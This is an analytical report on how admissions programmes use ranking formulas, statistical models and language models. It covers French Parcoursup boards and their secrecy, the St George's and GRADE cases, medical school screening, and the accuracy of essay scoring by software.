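The statement of motivation is better evidence, because a board can hardly use it without reading it. The auditors examined the 10 percent of programmes under most pressure in each of several sectors. Among 191 non-selective degrees, school results had a median weight of 83 percent and the statement had a median weight of zero. Only one of these degrees, in sociology, gave the statement substantial weight, at about 20 percent. The statement's median weight was also zero in preparatory classes. The model had only three variables for motivation, which may miss much of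 what a reader would notice. But it estimated a weight of 30 percent in one preparatory class, so it could detect use of the statement in at least some cases.

The model reproduced the preparatory classes' rankings much less well than those of the law degrees, but the precision scores don't establish why. The difference might come from teachers reading individual files, or from a formula that used data the model lacked.

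Applicants and their teachers took the statement seriously. In the auditors' survey, 86 percent of class teachers responsible for final-year pupils said they had helped their pupils write a statement for each of their choices. The statement was compulsory until 2024, and Roussel and colleagues report that more than 70 percent of programmes still ask for it.

The ethics committee described the boards' deliberation more favourably than the audit had a year earlier. Falque-Pierrotin and colleagues agreed with the audit that the great majority of programmes with many applicants gave their boards a pre-ranking from an arithmetical formula, and that almost none published it. But they said the board then draws up its own educational ranking, using further criteria that are often qualitative. Neither account gives the proportion of applicants whose rank the boards changed.

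### Secrecy and the Constitutional Council

Outsiders could not easily find out how boards used ranking tools, because the 2018 law protected the secrecy of their deliberations. After a decision, applicants could ask for the criteria and reasons in their own case, but nobody else had a right to see them. UNEF, a students' union, sued universities that refused to release their local algorithms. The administrative court in Guadeloupe favoured disclosure in February 2019, but the Council of State, the highest administrative court, rejected its reading of the law in June.

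The Cour des comptes doubted that boards deserved this protection. French law traditionally protects the juries of competitive examinations, whose decisions are final, whereas an admissions board only draws up a provisional ranking under the authority of the head of the institution. The auditors also argued that if discussion ends once the members have set the weights, nothing should prevent the publication of those weights.

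In decision 2020-834 QPC of 3 April 2020, the Constitutional Council allowed boards to use algorithms, provided that no decision is based solely on one and that the board, and then the head of the institution, assess the applicants' merits. The Council also held that the law went too far in denying the public any information about the criteria. After each admissions round, every institution must publish the criteria it used to examine applications and state how far it used algorithms to do so.

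This gave the public less than UNEF had sought. An institution can comply without releasing its coefficients. Falque-Pierrotin and colleagues understood the Council to regard publishing the algorithms themselves as disproportionate, but questioned whether the balance would look the same if each ranking's effect on other programmes were considered. The report also comes out after the decisions, so it is most useful to the following year's applicants.

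The first half of the ruling depends on what boards do, which is difficult to check. The CNIL considered Parcoursup compatible with European data protection law because it assumed that boards never ranked applicants by software alone. In 2019 one of its officials told a Senate committee that the authority was not 100 percent certain this was true in practice and lacked the means to inspect every institution's system.

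### Refusals in 2026

Applicants now get much more information than they did in 2018. Each programme's page on the platform lists its criteria with percentages, for example 60 percent for academic results, 4 percent for personal qualities and 2 percent for activities and interests. Applicants can also see which profiles received offers the year before. Roussel and colleagues report that one sought-after law degree "regularly" made offers to applicants with averages above 14 and "rarely" to those with 12.

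Courbon and Gumbs doubt that the listed percentages always match what boards do. They learned of a pupil who was rejected at the first stage of a selective programme's admissions process and asked why. The reply appeared to be based entirely on school marks, weighted by subject. It did not mention motivation, which the programme's page described as "essential" and weighted at 15 percent.

This is a single case, and the deputies don't name the programme. The board may have scored motivation but left it out of the letter, or saved it for a later stage that the pupil never reached. The second would still be a problem, because the page gave one set of percentages and the pupil could not have known that only marks counted at the start. As the example of A and B showed, a 15 percent criterion can reverse a close result.

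The deputies fear that the case reflects a wider practice. Given the number of files some boards receive, they suspect that pre-rankings use only easily quantified data, such as average marks, and ignore the more subjective parts of the file. Their suspicion is consistent with the zero weights that the auditors found for motivation statements in 2019, but it is not new evidence. They also quote a standard explanation given to applicants, which says that an algorithm calculated averages to help the board, not to replace it. They consider this quite inadequate because applicants can't tell from it whether anyone will study the whole file.

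Some selective programmes say more explicitly in their public reports that they may leave applicants unranked because of "the algorithmic rank obtained". This makes the pre-ranking a cut-off. If nobody reads the files below it, the software's score alone has excluded those applicants, which is hard to reconcile with the Constitutional Council's condition. A board could answer that it chose the cut-off and checked the files near it. Courbon and Gumbs don't say how many programmes use such a rule, but they question any first stage that relies on an algorithm alone and want programmes to display the rule more prominently.

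Applicants often can't find out whether there is such a rule. In April 2026 Roussel and colleagues complained that selective programmes publish tables describing the applicants they refused but don't indicate the simple criteria they used to refuse them. The ministry's instructions expressly ask for those criteria. The committee has made recommendations on the subject for eight years, and it warns that not disclosing the criteria increases suspicion wherever there is competition for places.

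Some programmes publish no report. Of those in the 2025 round, 73 percent supplied one, 3 percent were new and had no previous round to report on, and 12 percent were apprenticeships that do not examine applications. The remaining 12 percent had no report and no evident reason for lacking one. They made up about one in seven of the programmes that should have had a report, more than five years after the ruling that required these reports. The committee adds that the reports vary in how much detail they give.

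### How often do boards change the order?

The ministry and the university presidents reply that teachers choose the criteria and deliberate on the applications. In their view, a local algorithm is a calculation that teachers set up to save time, and the teachers still make the decision. In 2019 the ministry opposed a requirement to publish the formulas, arguing that it would mislead people into thinking that admission depended on the formulas alone.

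This reply is partly right. Teachers do choose how much weight the spreadsheet gives to subjects such as French and mathematics. A board may also have good reason to leave most of a pre-ranking unchanged, particularly for applicants far below the last one likely to receive an offer. The Cour des comptes found that most of the teachers it met favoured greater openness, so they, at least, did not seem to fear what it would reveal.

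The ministry's argument against publication is weaker. If boards often depart from the formula, publishing it with a count of the changes would show the public that admission did not depend on the formula alone. If boards publish neither, applicants have to guess. So far, the boards' critics and defenders have both argued without such a count.

To measure how much its board changes the pre-ranking, a programme would save the pre-ranking before the board meets and compare it with the list the programme submits, before the platform applies any quotas. The ministry could start with its own spreadsheet, which covered two-thirds of applicants in 2019.

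The count would have to focus on changes that could affect an offer, since most of the order on a list like Paris 1's affects nobody. If a board moved 100 people from below the last offer to above it, and 100 others the opposite way, the average change in rank might be tiny, but 200 people would get a different result. A useful statistic is therefore the number of applicants the board moved across that cutoff, as a share of the places on offer.

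Programmes would also need to record why they made each change. Some changes only correct the formula's input, such as filling in a missing mark, while others are judgements about an applicant, such as moving someone up because a teacher's comment explains a bad term. Counting both together would exaggerate how often programmes used judgement.

A low count would remain ambiguous, since a board might read every file carefully and agree with the formula. Records of which files members opened, and for how long, would help distinguish agreement from inattention. Better still, a few members could rank a random sample of files without seeing the pre-ranking. If their order closely matched the formula's, the board would have some reason to leave the list unchanged. If it differed substantially and the board still submitted the formula's order, the members' own judgement would have had little effect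 on the result. Programmes could publish all of these figures as totals, without revealing what anyone said about a particular applicant.

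## What happens when a model learns from past admissions decisions?

French boards choose the weights in their own formulas. A ranking tool can also learn from past decisions, as the model behind the American university's 1-to-10 score did. The inputs are earlier applicants' files, and the board's decisions on those files are the labels, or the answers the model learns to reproduce. For a new file, the model estimates how likely the board would have been to admit the applicant.

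A common version, logistic regression, takes a weighted sum of the file's features, plus a constant, and turns the total s into a probability:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s))

A sum of 0 gives a probability of 50 percent, and a sum of −2 gives 12 percent. If a board has long favoured applicants from certain schools, the model will tend to give those schools a positive weight, whether or not their pupils do better at university.

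Developers test such a model on past applications they left out of its training and count how often its predictions match the admissions board's decisions. This measures how closely the model reproduces those decisions, not whether they were right. If a board has been turning away strong applicants from small rural schools, a model that favoured them would score lower than one that repeated the board's mistake. A weak model can also score well. If a board rejects 85 percent of applicants, a rule that rejects everyone agrees with the board 85 percent of the time.

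Universities can't train a model on the later results of applicants they rejected, because they have no such results. Keir, Hu and colleagues (2023), who built a model for the Zucker School of Medicine in New York State, raise two more objections to training on later results in *Using artificial intelligence in medical school admissions screening*. More than 5,000 people apply to the school each year but only about 100 enter, which is too few to train a useful model, and a student who collects honours is not necessarily a better doctor. So most developers use past decisions, which admissions offices already have in large numbers.

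### St George's Hospital Medical School

In the 1980s St George's, a medical school in London, interviewed about a quarter of its applicants and offered places to roughly 70 percent of those it interviewed, so most of the selection happened on paper. Geoffrey Franglen, a member of staff who also assessed applications, wrote a program to take over this first stage, hoping to save time and remove inconsistencies between assessors. Franglen studied colleagues' choices and wrote the rules by hand, unlike in modern machine learning, but the aim was likewise to reproduce past decisions.

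By 1979 the program's scores had a correlation of 90 to 95 percent with the selection panel's gradings, according to *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*. IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* describes the result as agreement 90 to 95 percent of the time. These claims differ, because two sets of scores can correlate closely and still put many borderline applicants on opposite sides of a cut-off. The school took the match as proof that the program worked, and by 1982 the program was doing all of the initial selection.

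The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. The Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that investigated the school, found that applicants could lose 15 points for having a non-European name and that women lost 3 points on average for their sex. The editorial reports that as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. With around 500 interviews a year, that is equivalent to about one in eight.

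Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, discovered the weights by having two answers changed in one applicant's record. *A racist episode* (Collier, 2020) describes how he walked past an office in November 1986 where an administrator, William Evans, was entering applications. At Collier's request, Evans entered one applicant as male and Caucasian, and the score was 19. When Evans changed the same applicant to female and non-Caucasian, the score was 37. Higher scores were worse, and Evans explained that the first version would get an interview and the second would not. Collier wrote this account 34 years later and was a party to the dispute, but the 18-point gap exactly matches the sum of the two penalties that the Commission found.

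There were earlier chances to stop the program. Evans raised the problem in 1984, but a manager said to keep it confidential "lest Dr Collier should hear of it". Some staff also reviewed the program and noticed rules based on name and birthplace, but Franglen assured them that the rules came from earlier admissions data and would make only a marginal difference. When a program is meant to copy human selectors, tracing a rule to their past decisions sounds like a defence of the rule.

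Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the school to the Commission, which published its findings on 25 February 1988. Four days later, a minister told Parliament that the school accepted the allegations as proven and had revised its procedures (Hansard, *St. George's Medical School*, 1988). The school offered places to three applicants it had rejected.

According to the editorial, the program introduced no new bias and only reflected what the selectors were already doing. That is probably right about the average penalty, but with automation every applicant faced the same penalty, with no chance of reaching a more sympathetic assessor. The penalty also became easy to prove, because anyone with access could change the name or sex on a file and compare the scores, which no one can do with a panel's past decisions. St George's also admitted a larger share of students with non-European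 names than some of its rivals, 12 percent against 5 percent at Westminster Medical School, so other schools' selectors may have been no fairer.

### GRADE

The computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin used a statistical model called GRADE from 2013 to 2019 to organise applications to its PhD programme. Waters and Miikkulainen (2013, *GRADE*) report that applications had almost tripled since the early 1990s, while the department still gave every file at least two full reviews.

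GRADE's inputs included university marks, scores on the GRE (a standard American test for graduate applicants), previous institutions, research area, preferred supervisor and recommendation letters. Software reduced the letters to 50 numbers based on the words in them. The developers also tried the applicant's statement of purpose but dropped it because it did not improve the predictions. French boards similarly gave little weight to motivation statements in their rankings, although in GRADE's case the reason may only be that word counts are a crude way to read an essay. The model had no information about publications, awards or the standing of the people who wrote the letters.

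The developers fitted a logistic regression to 1,467 applications from 2009 to 2012. Their method penalises large weights, so features that add little end up with a weight of exactly zero. Only 58 of the 427 features kept a nonzero weight.

One of the most heavily weighted features was the department's own record of admitting people from the applicant's last institution. To avoid drawing conclusions from one or two cases, the developers blended each institution's record with a general starting estimate:

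estimated admission rate = (a + number admitted) ÷ (a + b + number of applicants)

If a = 1 and b = 9, for example, the starting estimate is 10 percent. An institution with 8 admissions from 20 past applicants then gets 9 ÷ 30, or 30 percent, and one with a single admission from 20 gets 2 ÷ 30, or about 7 percent. GRADE used the logarithm of the odds instead of the rate, but the effect is the same, and a new applicant gains or loses according to how the board judged earlier applicants from the same institution. The developers also gave the model a reputation label for each institution, "elite", "good" or "other", based on a survey of the department's staff.

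In 2013, GRADE matched the board's decision for 87.1 percent of 588 applicants, or about 512 people. The board admitted 92, so a rule that rejected everyone would have matched 496 decisions, only 16 fewer than GRADE. GRADE's developers say the accuracy figure means little by itself. They point to the two ends of the ranking, where GRADE could identify about half of the rejected applicants with almost no errors and about a tenth of the admitted ones with none.

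The department therefore used it for triage. GRADE converted each probability into a score on the 0-to-5 scale that reviewers used, and the score determined how much reading a file got:

| GRADE score | Files | Label | Reviewer's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 4.4 | 27 | Likely admit | Check |
| Above 3.83, up to 4.4 | 148 | Possible admit | Full review |
| 3.83 or below | 413 | Likely reject | Check |

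In a check, a reviewer looked for things the model could not take into account, such as publications or an unusual home institution. A check took four minutes, compared with an average of twenty for a full review. Reviewers who agreed with the model's score could move on without entering their own, but those who disagreed had to do the full review and enter a score, which took about five times as long.

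Of the 440 files in the two groups for checking, 362 got only a check. When GRADE's score differed from a reviewer's, it was usually lower, and the largest gaps were on files that GRADE scored near the bottom and reviewers scored in the middle. So the worst errors that reviewers found were in the group that the department had asked them to read least. Many of these applicants would not have won a place anyway, and the board sent 103 files to a second round, including some where a reviewer had disagreed with the score.

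Waters and Miikkulainen estimate that reviewing with GRADE took 145 hours instead of 549, a saving of 74 percent. The 145 hours exclude 150 full reviews by members who had been told only to check. Those reviews would have taken about 50 hours, and the developers say they did not affect the outcome. The 549 hours are based on the assumption that reviews without GRADE would have taken longer than twenty minutes each. Counting the extra reviews and assuming twenty minutes per full review gives about 195 hours instead of 405, a saving of about 210 hours, or roughly half.

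In a 2012 trial, reviewers did not see GRADE's scores, and a file left the process after one full reading only if the reviewer favoured rejection and GRADE predicted it. The number of reviews fell by 24 percent. In 2013, reviewers saw the scores and often just confirmed them quickly instead of reading the file independently. This accounted for much of the extra saving that year, when full reviews per applicant were 71 percent below the 2011 level.

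### The criticism of 2020

GRADE drew little attention outside the department until its developers agreed to speak to physicists at the University of Maryland. On 30 November 2020, the day before the talk, Yasmeen Musthafa, a doctoral student in plasma physics, criticised the system on Twitter. During the talk, the Texas department tweeted that it knew such systems could encode bias and had therefore phased GRADE out, according to The Register's *Uni revealed it killed off its PhD-applicant screening AI* (2020).

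Critics said that GRADE could disadvantage women and minority applicants even without using sex or race directly, because other recorded features could act as proxies for those traits. Inside Higher Ed reported their examples, including a low value for women's colleges and historically Black universities, and letters that describe women as "caring" where they might call a man "assertive". Manish Raghavan, who researched algorithmic bias at Cornell University, was surprised that nobody seemed to have compared scores across groups.

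Miikkulainen answered that reviewers had not used gender or ethnic origin, because both received zero weight when the developers added them to the model as an experiment. This is limited evidence, because the method gives zero weight to any feature that adds little predictive value beyond the others, as it did for most features in GRADE. If letters and institutions already captured the effect of an applicant's sex, adding sex would have improved the predictions very little. The result counts against a large separate penalty like the one at St George's, but it doesn't rule out an indirect one.

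The university's graduate school said in a statement to Texas Standard that the department had stopped using GRADE in early 2020 because changes in data and software had made it hard to maintain. The tweet gave a different reason. The graduate school also said that GRADE had never made decisions, because at least one faculty member "directly evaluates applicants at each stage".

The 2013 process fits that description, but 362 of the 588 applicants got only a check of about four minutes from a reviewer who could see the score. Steve Rolston, who chaired Maryland's physics department, told Inside Higher Ed that a reviewer who knows the algorithm rejected someone will inevitably read the file differently. Experiments on how people use scores are relevant to that claim. Rolston also objected that GRADE built in whatever biases the board had in 2013.

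### Medical schools

American medical schools have gone further with the same method, usually to decide whom to interview. Applications to New York University's Grossman School of Medicine rose from about 6,500 to just under 10,000 a year after it announced full-tuition scholarships for every student. Marc Triola, who led work on the school's screening model, described tests of the model in *Do What You Do Better*, an episode of the *Academic Medicine* podcast.

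The developers trained the model on faculty screeners' decisions on more than 14,000 applications from 2013 to 2017. It sorts applicants into invite, hold and reject. They first ran it for an admissions season without showing the screeners its output, then compared the results. In another season they randomly assigned applicants to faculty screening or to the model, a stronger test than most admissions tools have had. Triola reports that the model reproduced faculty screening accurately and that the team found no new bias when it compared outcomes by gender and for groups under-represented in medicine. The model was much less reliable on ambiguous middle cases than on clear invitations and rejections, according to *Which Medical Schools Use AI to Screen Applications?*, a guide from the admissions consultancy MedEdits.

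Random assignment makes this a fair comparison between two ways of screening, but faculty judgement is still the standard. If faculty undervalued some kind of applicant before 2018, a successful trial would show that the model does too. Triola accepts this and says the model is "not a magical cure" for biases in the earlier screening.

Triola estimates that the model saves about 6,000 faculty hours a year. *AI will now read your medical school application*, an article from the Association of American Medical Colleges, puts the school's total manual screening time at just over 6,000 hours. Both numbers are rough, but they suggest that the model replaced nearly all of the faculty's first reading. Triola stresses that the admissions committee still makes the final decision.

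The Zucker model is easier to examine because Keir and colleagues published more detail. They used records of 22,258 applicants over five years, with 20 inputs per applicant, to predict whether the school had offered an interview. On files held back for testing, the model matched the school's decision 88 percent of the time. The school interviews 700 to 800 of its 5,000 applicants, so rejecting everyone would match about 85 percent of the time. The area under the curve is a better measure of the model's ability. It was 0.93, which means the model scores a randomly chosen invited applicant above a randomly chosen rejected one 93 percent of the time. The model still missed 26 percent of the applicants the school had invited, and 37 percent of those it recommended had not been invited.

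Some of the model's inputs show how it can preserve a practice without anyone deciding to keep it. The features that mattered most to its predictions included the date the applicant submitted the form and a connection to the institution, such as a relative who worked for the medical school or its hospitals. Keir and colleagues write that a uniform standard means no applicant gains from irrelevant characteristics, but a family connection is hard to describe as a qualification for medicine. They also suggest using such models to check whether a school follows its stated priorities. The model had no access to personal statements or recommendation letters, which carry considerable weight in the school's scoring guide.

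The researchers then simulated a full season with 6,092 applicants. The model invited 412, passed 1,689 uncertain cases to people and rejected the remaining 3,991. They report 96 percent accuracy for the combined process. This figure is higher because it includes the cases people handled, which almost always count as correct when accuracy is measured against human decisions. About 3 percent of all rejections, or roughly 150, were of applicants the school had chosen to interview.

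The model rejected Latino and African American applicants at lower rates than applicants overall, but it was somewhat less likely to invite African American applicants. Native American applicants did worse on both measures. With only 36 of them, the model had too few to learn from, and the researchers recommended that a person read all of their files. The comparisons don't account for qualifications, so they cannot show whether the differences were fair.

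Zucker now uses a model for the first screening. Rona Woldenberg, its associate dean for admissions, told the AAMC that this cut the pool for committee review from 5,000 to between 1,500 and 2,000. Committee members read the "yes" and "further review" groups, so they don't review the other 3,000 to 3,500 applicants. If the live model wrongly rejects people at the simulated rate, those applicants include well over 100 a year whom the earlier screeners would have interviewed. Some of those invitations may have been mistakes. About half of the applicants with middling scores from Zucker's evaluators got an interview, so the human standard was inconsistent.

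MedEdits counts NYU and Zucker as the only American medical schools with confirmed, published systems in live use in 2026. However, *Using Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Screening and Selection of Medical School Applicants* (Hoover, Greene and colleagues, 2025) reports that Geisinger, a health system with its own medical school, also uses machine learning in its review process, saving committee members about 150 hours a year. Geisinger plans to add summaries of the applicants it interviews.

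### Wrong grades in residency applications

American medical graduates apply for residencies, the hospital posts in which they train as specialists. Researchers have built imitation models for residency selection too. In *Development and Validation of a Machine-Learning-Based Decision Support Tool*, Burk-Rafel, Reinstein and colleagues used 8,243 applications to one large internal medicine programme. But the best-documented recent errors come from the more basic step of getting applicants' records into the software correctly.

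Cortex, a review platform from the company Thalamus, extracts grades from transcripts and shows how each one compares with others at the same medical school and at other schools. From July 2025 it was free to every programme that used the national residency application service, and the AAMC said it halved screening time on average. That autumn, programmes and schools found that Cortex was displaying some wrong grades. Thalamus said in *Cortex Core Clerkship Grades and Transcript Normalization* (2025), published on 6 October, that no scoring or selection algorithm used the extracted grades and that reviewers should verify them against the official transcript.

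Ten days later, in *A Community Update on Cortex Transcript Normalization* (2025), Thalamus blamed the errors on text recognition of poor or misaligned documents and put accuracy after its corrections at over 99.3 percent. At 99.3 percent accuracy per grade, an applicant with seven grades processed this way would have about a 5 percent chance of at least one error (1 − 0.993⁷) if errors were independent. They probably cluster in badly scanned transcripts, so fewer applicants would be affected, but some would have several wrong grades.

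Thalamus had received only ten reports of inaccurate grades, and it said that reviewers had found the correct grade on the official documents in every case. Someone has to notice an error to report it, so the reports can't show how often a reviewer accepted a wrong grade without opening the transcript. The company found no evidence that the errors had affected interviews, and about 10 percent of programmes had used Cortex to evaluate and select applicants by then. It chose not to email every applicant, to avoid what it called unnecessary panic, so applicants who might have spotted a wrong grade had no direct warning to look for one.

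### What the reviewers still did

In all of the selection systems, people kept a role, but they did very different amounts of reading for applicants with poor scores.

| System | Work left to people | Applicants with poor scores |
|---|---|---|
| St George's, from 1982 | Entering forms, interviewing those the program selected | No assessor's reading at the first stage |
| GRADE, 2013 | Full reviews of the middle group, checks of the rest, a final meeting | A check of about four minutes, then a full review if the reviewer disagreed |
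| NYU | Final decisions on interviews and places | A recommendation to reject, which the committee can overrule |
| Zucker | Reading the "yes" and "further review" groups | Outside the pool for committee review |

GRADE's reviewers could rescue an applicant with a low score, though their review was hurried. Zucker's committee is less able to do so because its members concentrate on the other two groups. Admissions leaders told the AAMC that staff review the tools' recommendations to confirm that the criteria have been met, a narrower task than judging the whole file. At St George's, interviewers could assess only the people the program had let through.

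How much of each file reviewers read also affects any model later trained on their decisions. GRADE's first training data came from years when people had read every file in full. If the department had retrained it on the 2013 decisions, 62 percent of the new labels would have come from files that a reviewer had only checked, with GRADE's score in view. A school that retrains on applicants its model rejected and nobody read would be training the model to repeat its own decisions. The model's measured accuracy would probably rise, even if it had become no better at identifying good applicants.

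## Can language models score application essays?

The models in the previous section made little use of applicants' writing. A language model can score essays directly, which makes it attractive to universities that struggle to read all the essays they receive.

### Virginia Tech's second reader

Virginia Tech asks each applicant for four short answers of at most 120 words. Two people used to score every answer, and the admissions office recruited 200 to 300 faculty and staff volunteers a year to do it. Since the 2025–26 cycle, a model has replaced one of the two, and a second person scores the answer only if the first two scores differ by more than two points out of 12. Neither the person nor the model receives details that identify the applicant. Admissions staff then weigh the essays alongside grades, course difficulty and the intended major, and the essays count for more in some majors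 than in others.

Louis Hickman, a psychologist who works on machine learning and employment, leads the research team behind the model, according to Virginia Tech. Juan Espinoza, the head of enrolment, said in August 2025 that the team had tried models trained to predict past essay scores, as well as several ways of prompting and fine-tuning. It chose the vote among three language models because the resulting scores differed least from those of human readers. With 12 possible scores, the three models can all give different ones, so the system also needs a rule for when no two agree.

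In Gecker's report, Espinoza puts the saving at "at least 8,000 hours". The 57,622 applicants for 2025 would have written four answers each, or 230,488 in total. Reading each answer once, at two minutes per answer, would take 7,683 hours, slightly less than Espinoza's figure. Split among 200 readers, that is about 38 hours each, or roughly one working week.

The net saving depends on how often the scores disagree. If one answer in five goes to a second person, the extra readings take about 1,540 hours, though third readers also took some time under the old system. The university doesn't appear to have published the rate of disagreement. A person still spends about eight minutes reading each applicant's answers, half as long as before.

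Virginia Tech expected to send decisions in late January 2026, a month earlier than usual. That month, Bloomberg Government's *Colleges Are Letting AI Bots Help Make Decisions on Who to Admit* (2026) reported that AI would bring thousands of students faster decisions, and named Virginia Tech among the colleges using it. This evidence concerns only speed, and no figures on the accuracy of the first cycle's scores appear to be public, although Espinoza had promised research papers. The university doesn't appear to have announced any change to its scoring for 2026–27, and its Common App profile, *Virginia Tech*, still lists four required statements.

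### What the disagreement rule misses

Virginia Tech presents the two-point rule as a safeguard, and it catches some errors. Suppose an essay deserves a 9. If the person gives it 6 and the model gives it 9, the scores differ by three points and a second person reads the essay. But if both give it 6, the applicant keeps the 6. Even if the model gave it 8, no second person would read it, because the scores would differ by exactly two points.

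The old system could miss the same errors, and it allowed two readers to give scores of 5 and 9 without calling in a third. The new threshold is tighter, but that doesn't make the check twice as strict, because a model built to predict a typical reader's score will probably be closer to the first reader's score than a second reader would be.

The value of a second reader, like that of the vote among three models, depends on whether the readers make different mistakes. If each model gets 20 percent of essays wrong and their mistakes are independent, at least two of the three are wrong on 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or 10.4 percent of essays. If they all make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 20 percent.

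To test how far models share their mistakes, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, had three models from different companies mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. All three models erred in the same direction on 63.4 percent of the assignments used for testing, compared with the 18.8 percent expected if their errors were independent. Combining the models did not reliably improve on the best single one.

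The main error the models shared was bunching marks in the middle of the scale. The table shows how far, on average, the models' marks were from the human marks on the British scale of 0 to 100, where 70 or above is first-class.

| Human mark | Average error of the models' marks |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | 11.6 too high |
| 50–59 | 2.9 too high |
| 60–64 | 1.7 too low |
| 65–69 | 3.9 too low |
| 70 and above | 11.9 too low |

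These were coursework and examination answers, not admissions essays, and the models had seen no locally marked examples. Espinoza says Virginia Tech trained its model on past applicants' essays, which may reduce the problem. If its model does bunch scores, the two-point rule will work better for some essays than for others. For example, the model might give an outstanding essay 8. A second person would then check the essay if the first reader had rightly given it 12, but not if the first reader had wrongly given it 8. Such a model would also confirm the middling scores that the *BiasEye* reviewers said they gave when tired.

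The university could measure how much the rule misses by asking two more people to score a random sample of the unflagged answers.

### North Carolina's writing score

The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC) has used software to score application essays since 2019, before ChatGPT was released. Its tool, Project Essay Grade (PEG), comes from Measurement Incorporated. The first version, in 1966, used linear regression on features such as word count, sentence length and punctuation to predict the score a human would give, according to *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The current version uses machine learning but still matches an essay's characteristics with the scores people gave to similar essays.

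The Daily Tar Heel, the student newspaper, obtained the contract documents. In its article *Documents reveal UNC admissions has used AI to review grammar and writing* (2025), Rachelle Feldman, the vice provost for enrolment, explains that the university trained PEG on scores from its strongest evaluators. After pilot studies in 2018 and 2019, the university approved a model that scores each essay's writing quality from 1 to 4. The university sends essays to the company without identifying information. It budgeted up to $53,000 for the service in 2024–25, less than half a percent of the admissions office's budget.

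According to Feldman, the score doesn't eliminate anyone in a first round, and no decision would rest on it alone. Evaluators consider it alongside the rest of the application and can override it.

The university has described PEG's role in two ways. Feldman says it frees evaluators to read for content instead of grammar. But in The Daily Tar Heel's *UNC confirms admissions essays are reviewed by Durham-based company's technology* (2025), the university's press office calls the score an extra data point that helps reviewers "validate their scoring". If evaluators no longer judge the writing, they have no score of their own for PEG to validate, and little reason to use the override. The press office also says an evaluator reads every essay, which is compatible with both accounts, but in Feldman's version only the software systematically assesses the writing.

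In an earlier statement, quoted in EdScoop's *UNC uses AI to auto-score enrollment application essays*, the university said it had no legal obligation to require or read essays. It updated its admissions website after complaints from applicants and parents. Gecker quotes the updated site as saying that trained people evaluate every application "comprehensively".

### How closely do models match human readers?

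The best-known earlier study of machine-read admissions essays, Lira and colleagues' *Using artificial intelligence to assess personal qualities in college admissions* (2023), looked at what applicants had done rather than how well they wrote. Research assistants and admissions officers marked which of seven personal qualities appeared in 3,131 essays about activities and jobs. The researchers trained language models on these labels and used them to score the essays of 309,594 applicants. The models reproduced the human labels across demographic groups, and the scores improved predictions of who would graduate within six years.

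Graduation is a better test than agreement with past decisions. But the applicants applied in 2008 and 2009, according to Times Higher Education's *Using AI in admissions ‘more equitable and transparent’*. None of them could have used a chatbot, so the result may not hold for essays written today.

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, compared a language model's essay scores with admissions officers' ratings in a study of an American master's programme in public policy. The model scored essays from 1 to 5 on seven dimensions, including grammar, clarity and commitment to public service. Five officers rated up to 100 essays each, and the researchers used those ratings to weight the dimensions. The combined score had a correlation of 0.70 with the officers' ratings, so it accounted for about half of the variation in them (0.7² = 0.49).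 The match would probably have been weaker if the researchers had not fitted the weights to these officers' ratings.

Most of the other evidence comes from student essays outside admissions. Researchers usually measure agreement with quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − Σ(w × O) ÷ Σ(w × E)

For each possible pair of scores, O is the share of essays that received that pair, and E is the share that would have received it by chance. The weight w is proportional to the square of the difference between the two scores, so a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

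Li and colleagues reviewed 65 studies and found kappas, a measure of agreement, from 0.00 to 0.97. They did not average the results because the studies differed too much. Many of the studies used older models, mainly GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and 55 of the 65 used language-learning tasks. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska found moderate to high agreement on overall scores with strong open-weight models, but they used public collections of essays. Results can be quite different with a university's own essays and standards.

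Corsi and colleagues found that the same models and prompts performed differently across universities, with a best kappa of 0.62 at Cambridge, 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.35 at Manchester Metropolitan. Differences in the spread of marks explained only about an eighth of the gap in average error between Cambridge and Manchester Metropolitan. Human markers also disagree with each other, and earlier studies of comparable work found correlations between two markers of 0.47 to 0.93. The best model's rank correlation with human marks at Cambridge, 0.67, was within that range. At the other two universities, the models were near the bottom of the range or below it.

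Newer models seem to be much more stable when they score the same essay repeatedly. Gaggioli, Casaburi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment*, had five models, including GPT-4, score 67 Italian student essays three times each. Each model's rankings were only weakly consistent from one round to the next, and agreement with human scores was not statistically significant. The models that Corsi and colleagues tested in March 2026 gave almost the same marks across five runs. However, a stable model that undervalues an essay will give it a low score every time.

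Changing the prompt can change the marks. Corsi and colleagues tested 27 versions, varying the amount of detail about the marking criteria, the information about typical marks and the order of the scoring steps. Gemini 3 Flash's typical error ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 points depending on the version, while GPT-5.4's ranged only from 8.8 to 9.5. Giving the models the university's full rubric helped none of them and made Gemini considerably worse. Telling them not to bunch marks in the middle didn't help either. A university therefore can't assume that its written criteria will work as well for a model as for a person, or that a prompt tested elsewhere will suit its own applicants.

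Removing names does not remove every sign of an applicant's background. *Algorithmic Tradeoffs, Applied NLP, and the State-of-the-Art Fallacy* (2025) reuses 238,892 application essays to the University of California and reports that earlier papers on the same essays found biases similar to those of admission test scores. Huang and Wilson (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, compared language models with an older type of scoring system. Both differed from human scores for pupils still learning English. The overall gaps were larger with the older system and subtler with the language models.

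In *Using Large Language Models to Support High-Volume Application Review*, Aggarwal, Kobak and Howarter (2026) used GPT-5.2 to score about 1,200 statements of 500 to 2,000 words for a summer research programme at Purdue University. The model had to give reasons for each score and quote the statement. Scoring took 4.6 hours and cost $25. A coordinator then reviewed the results in about four hours, starting with the highest scores, and chose the shortlist.

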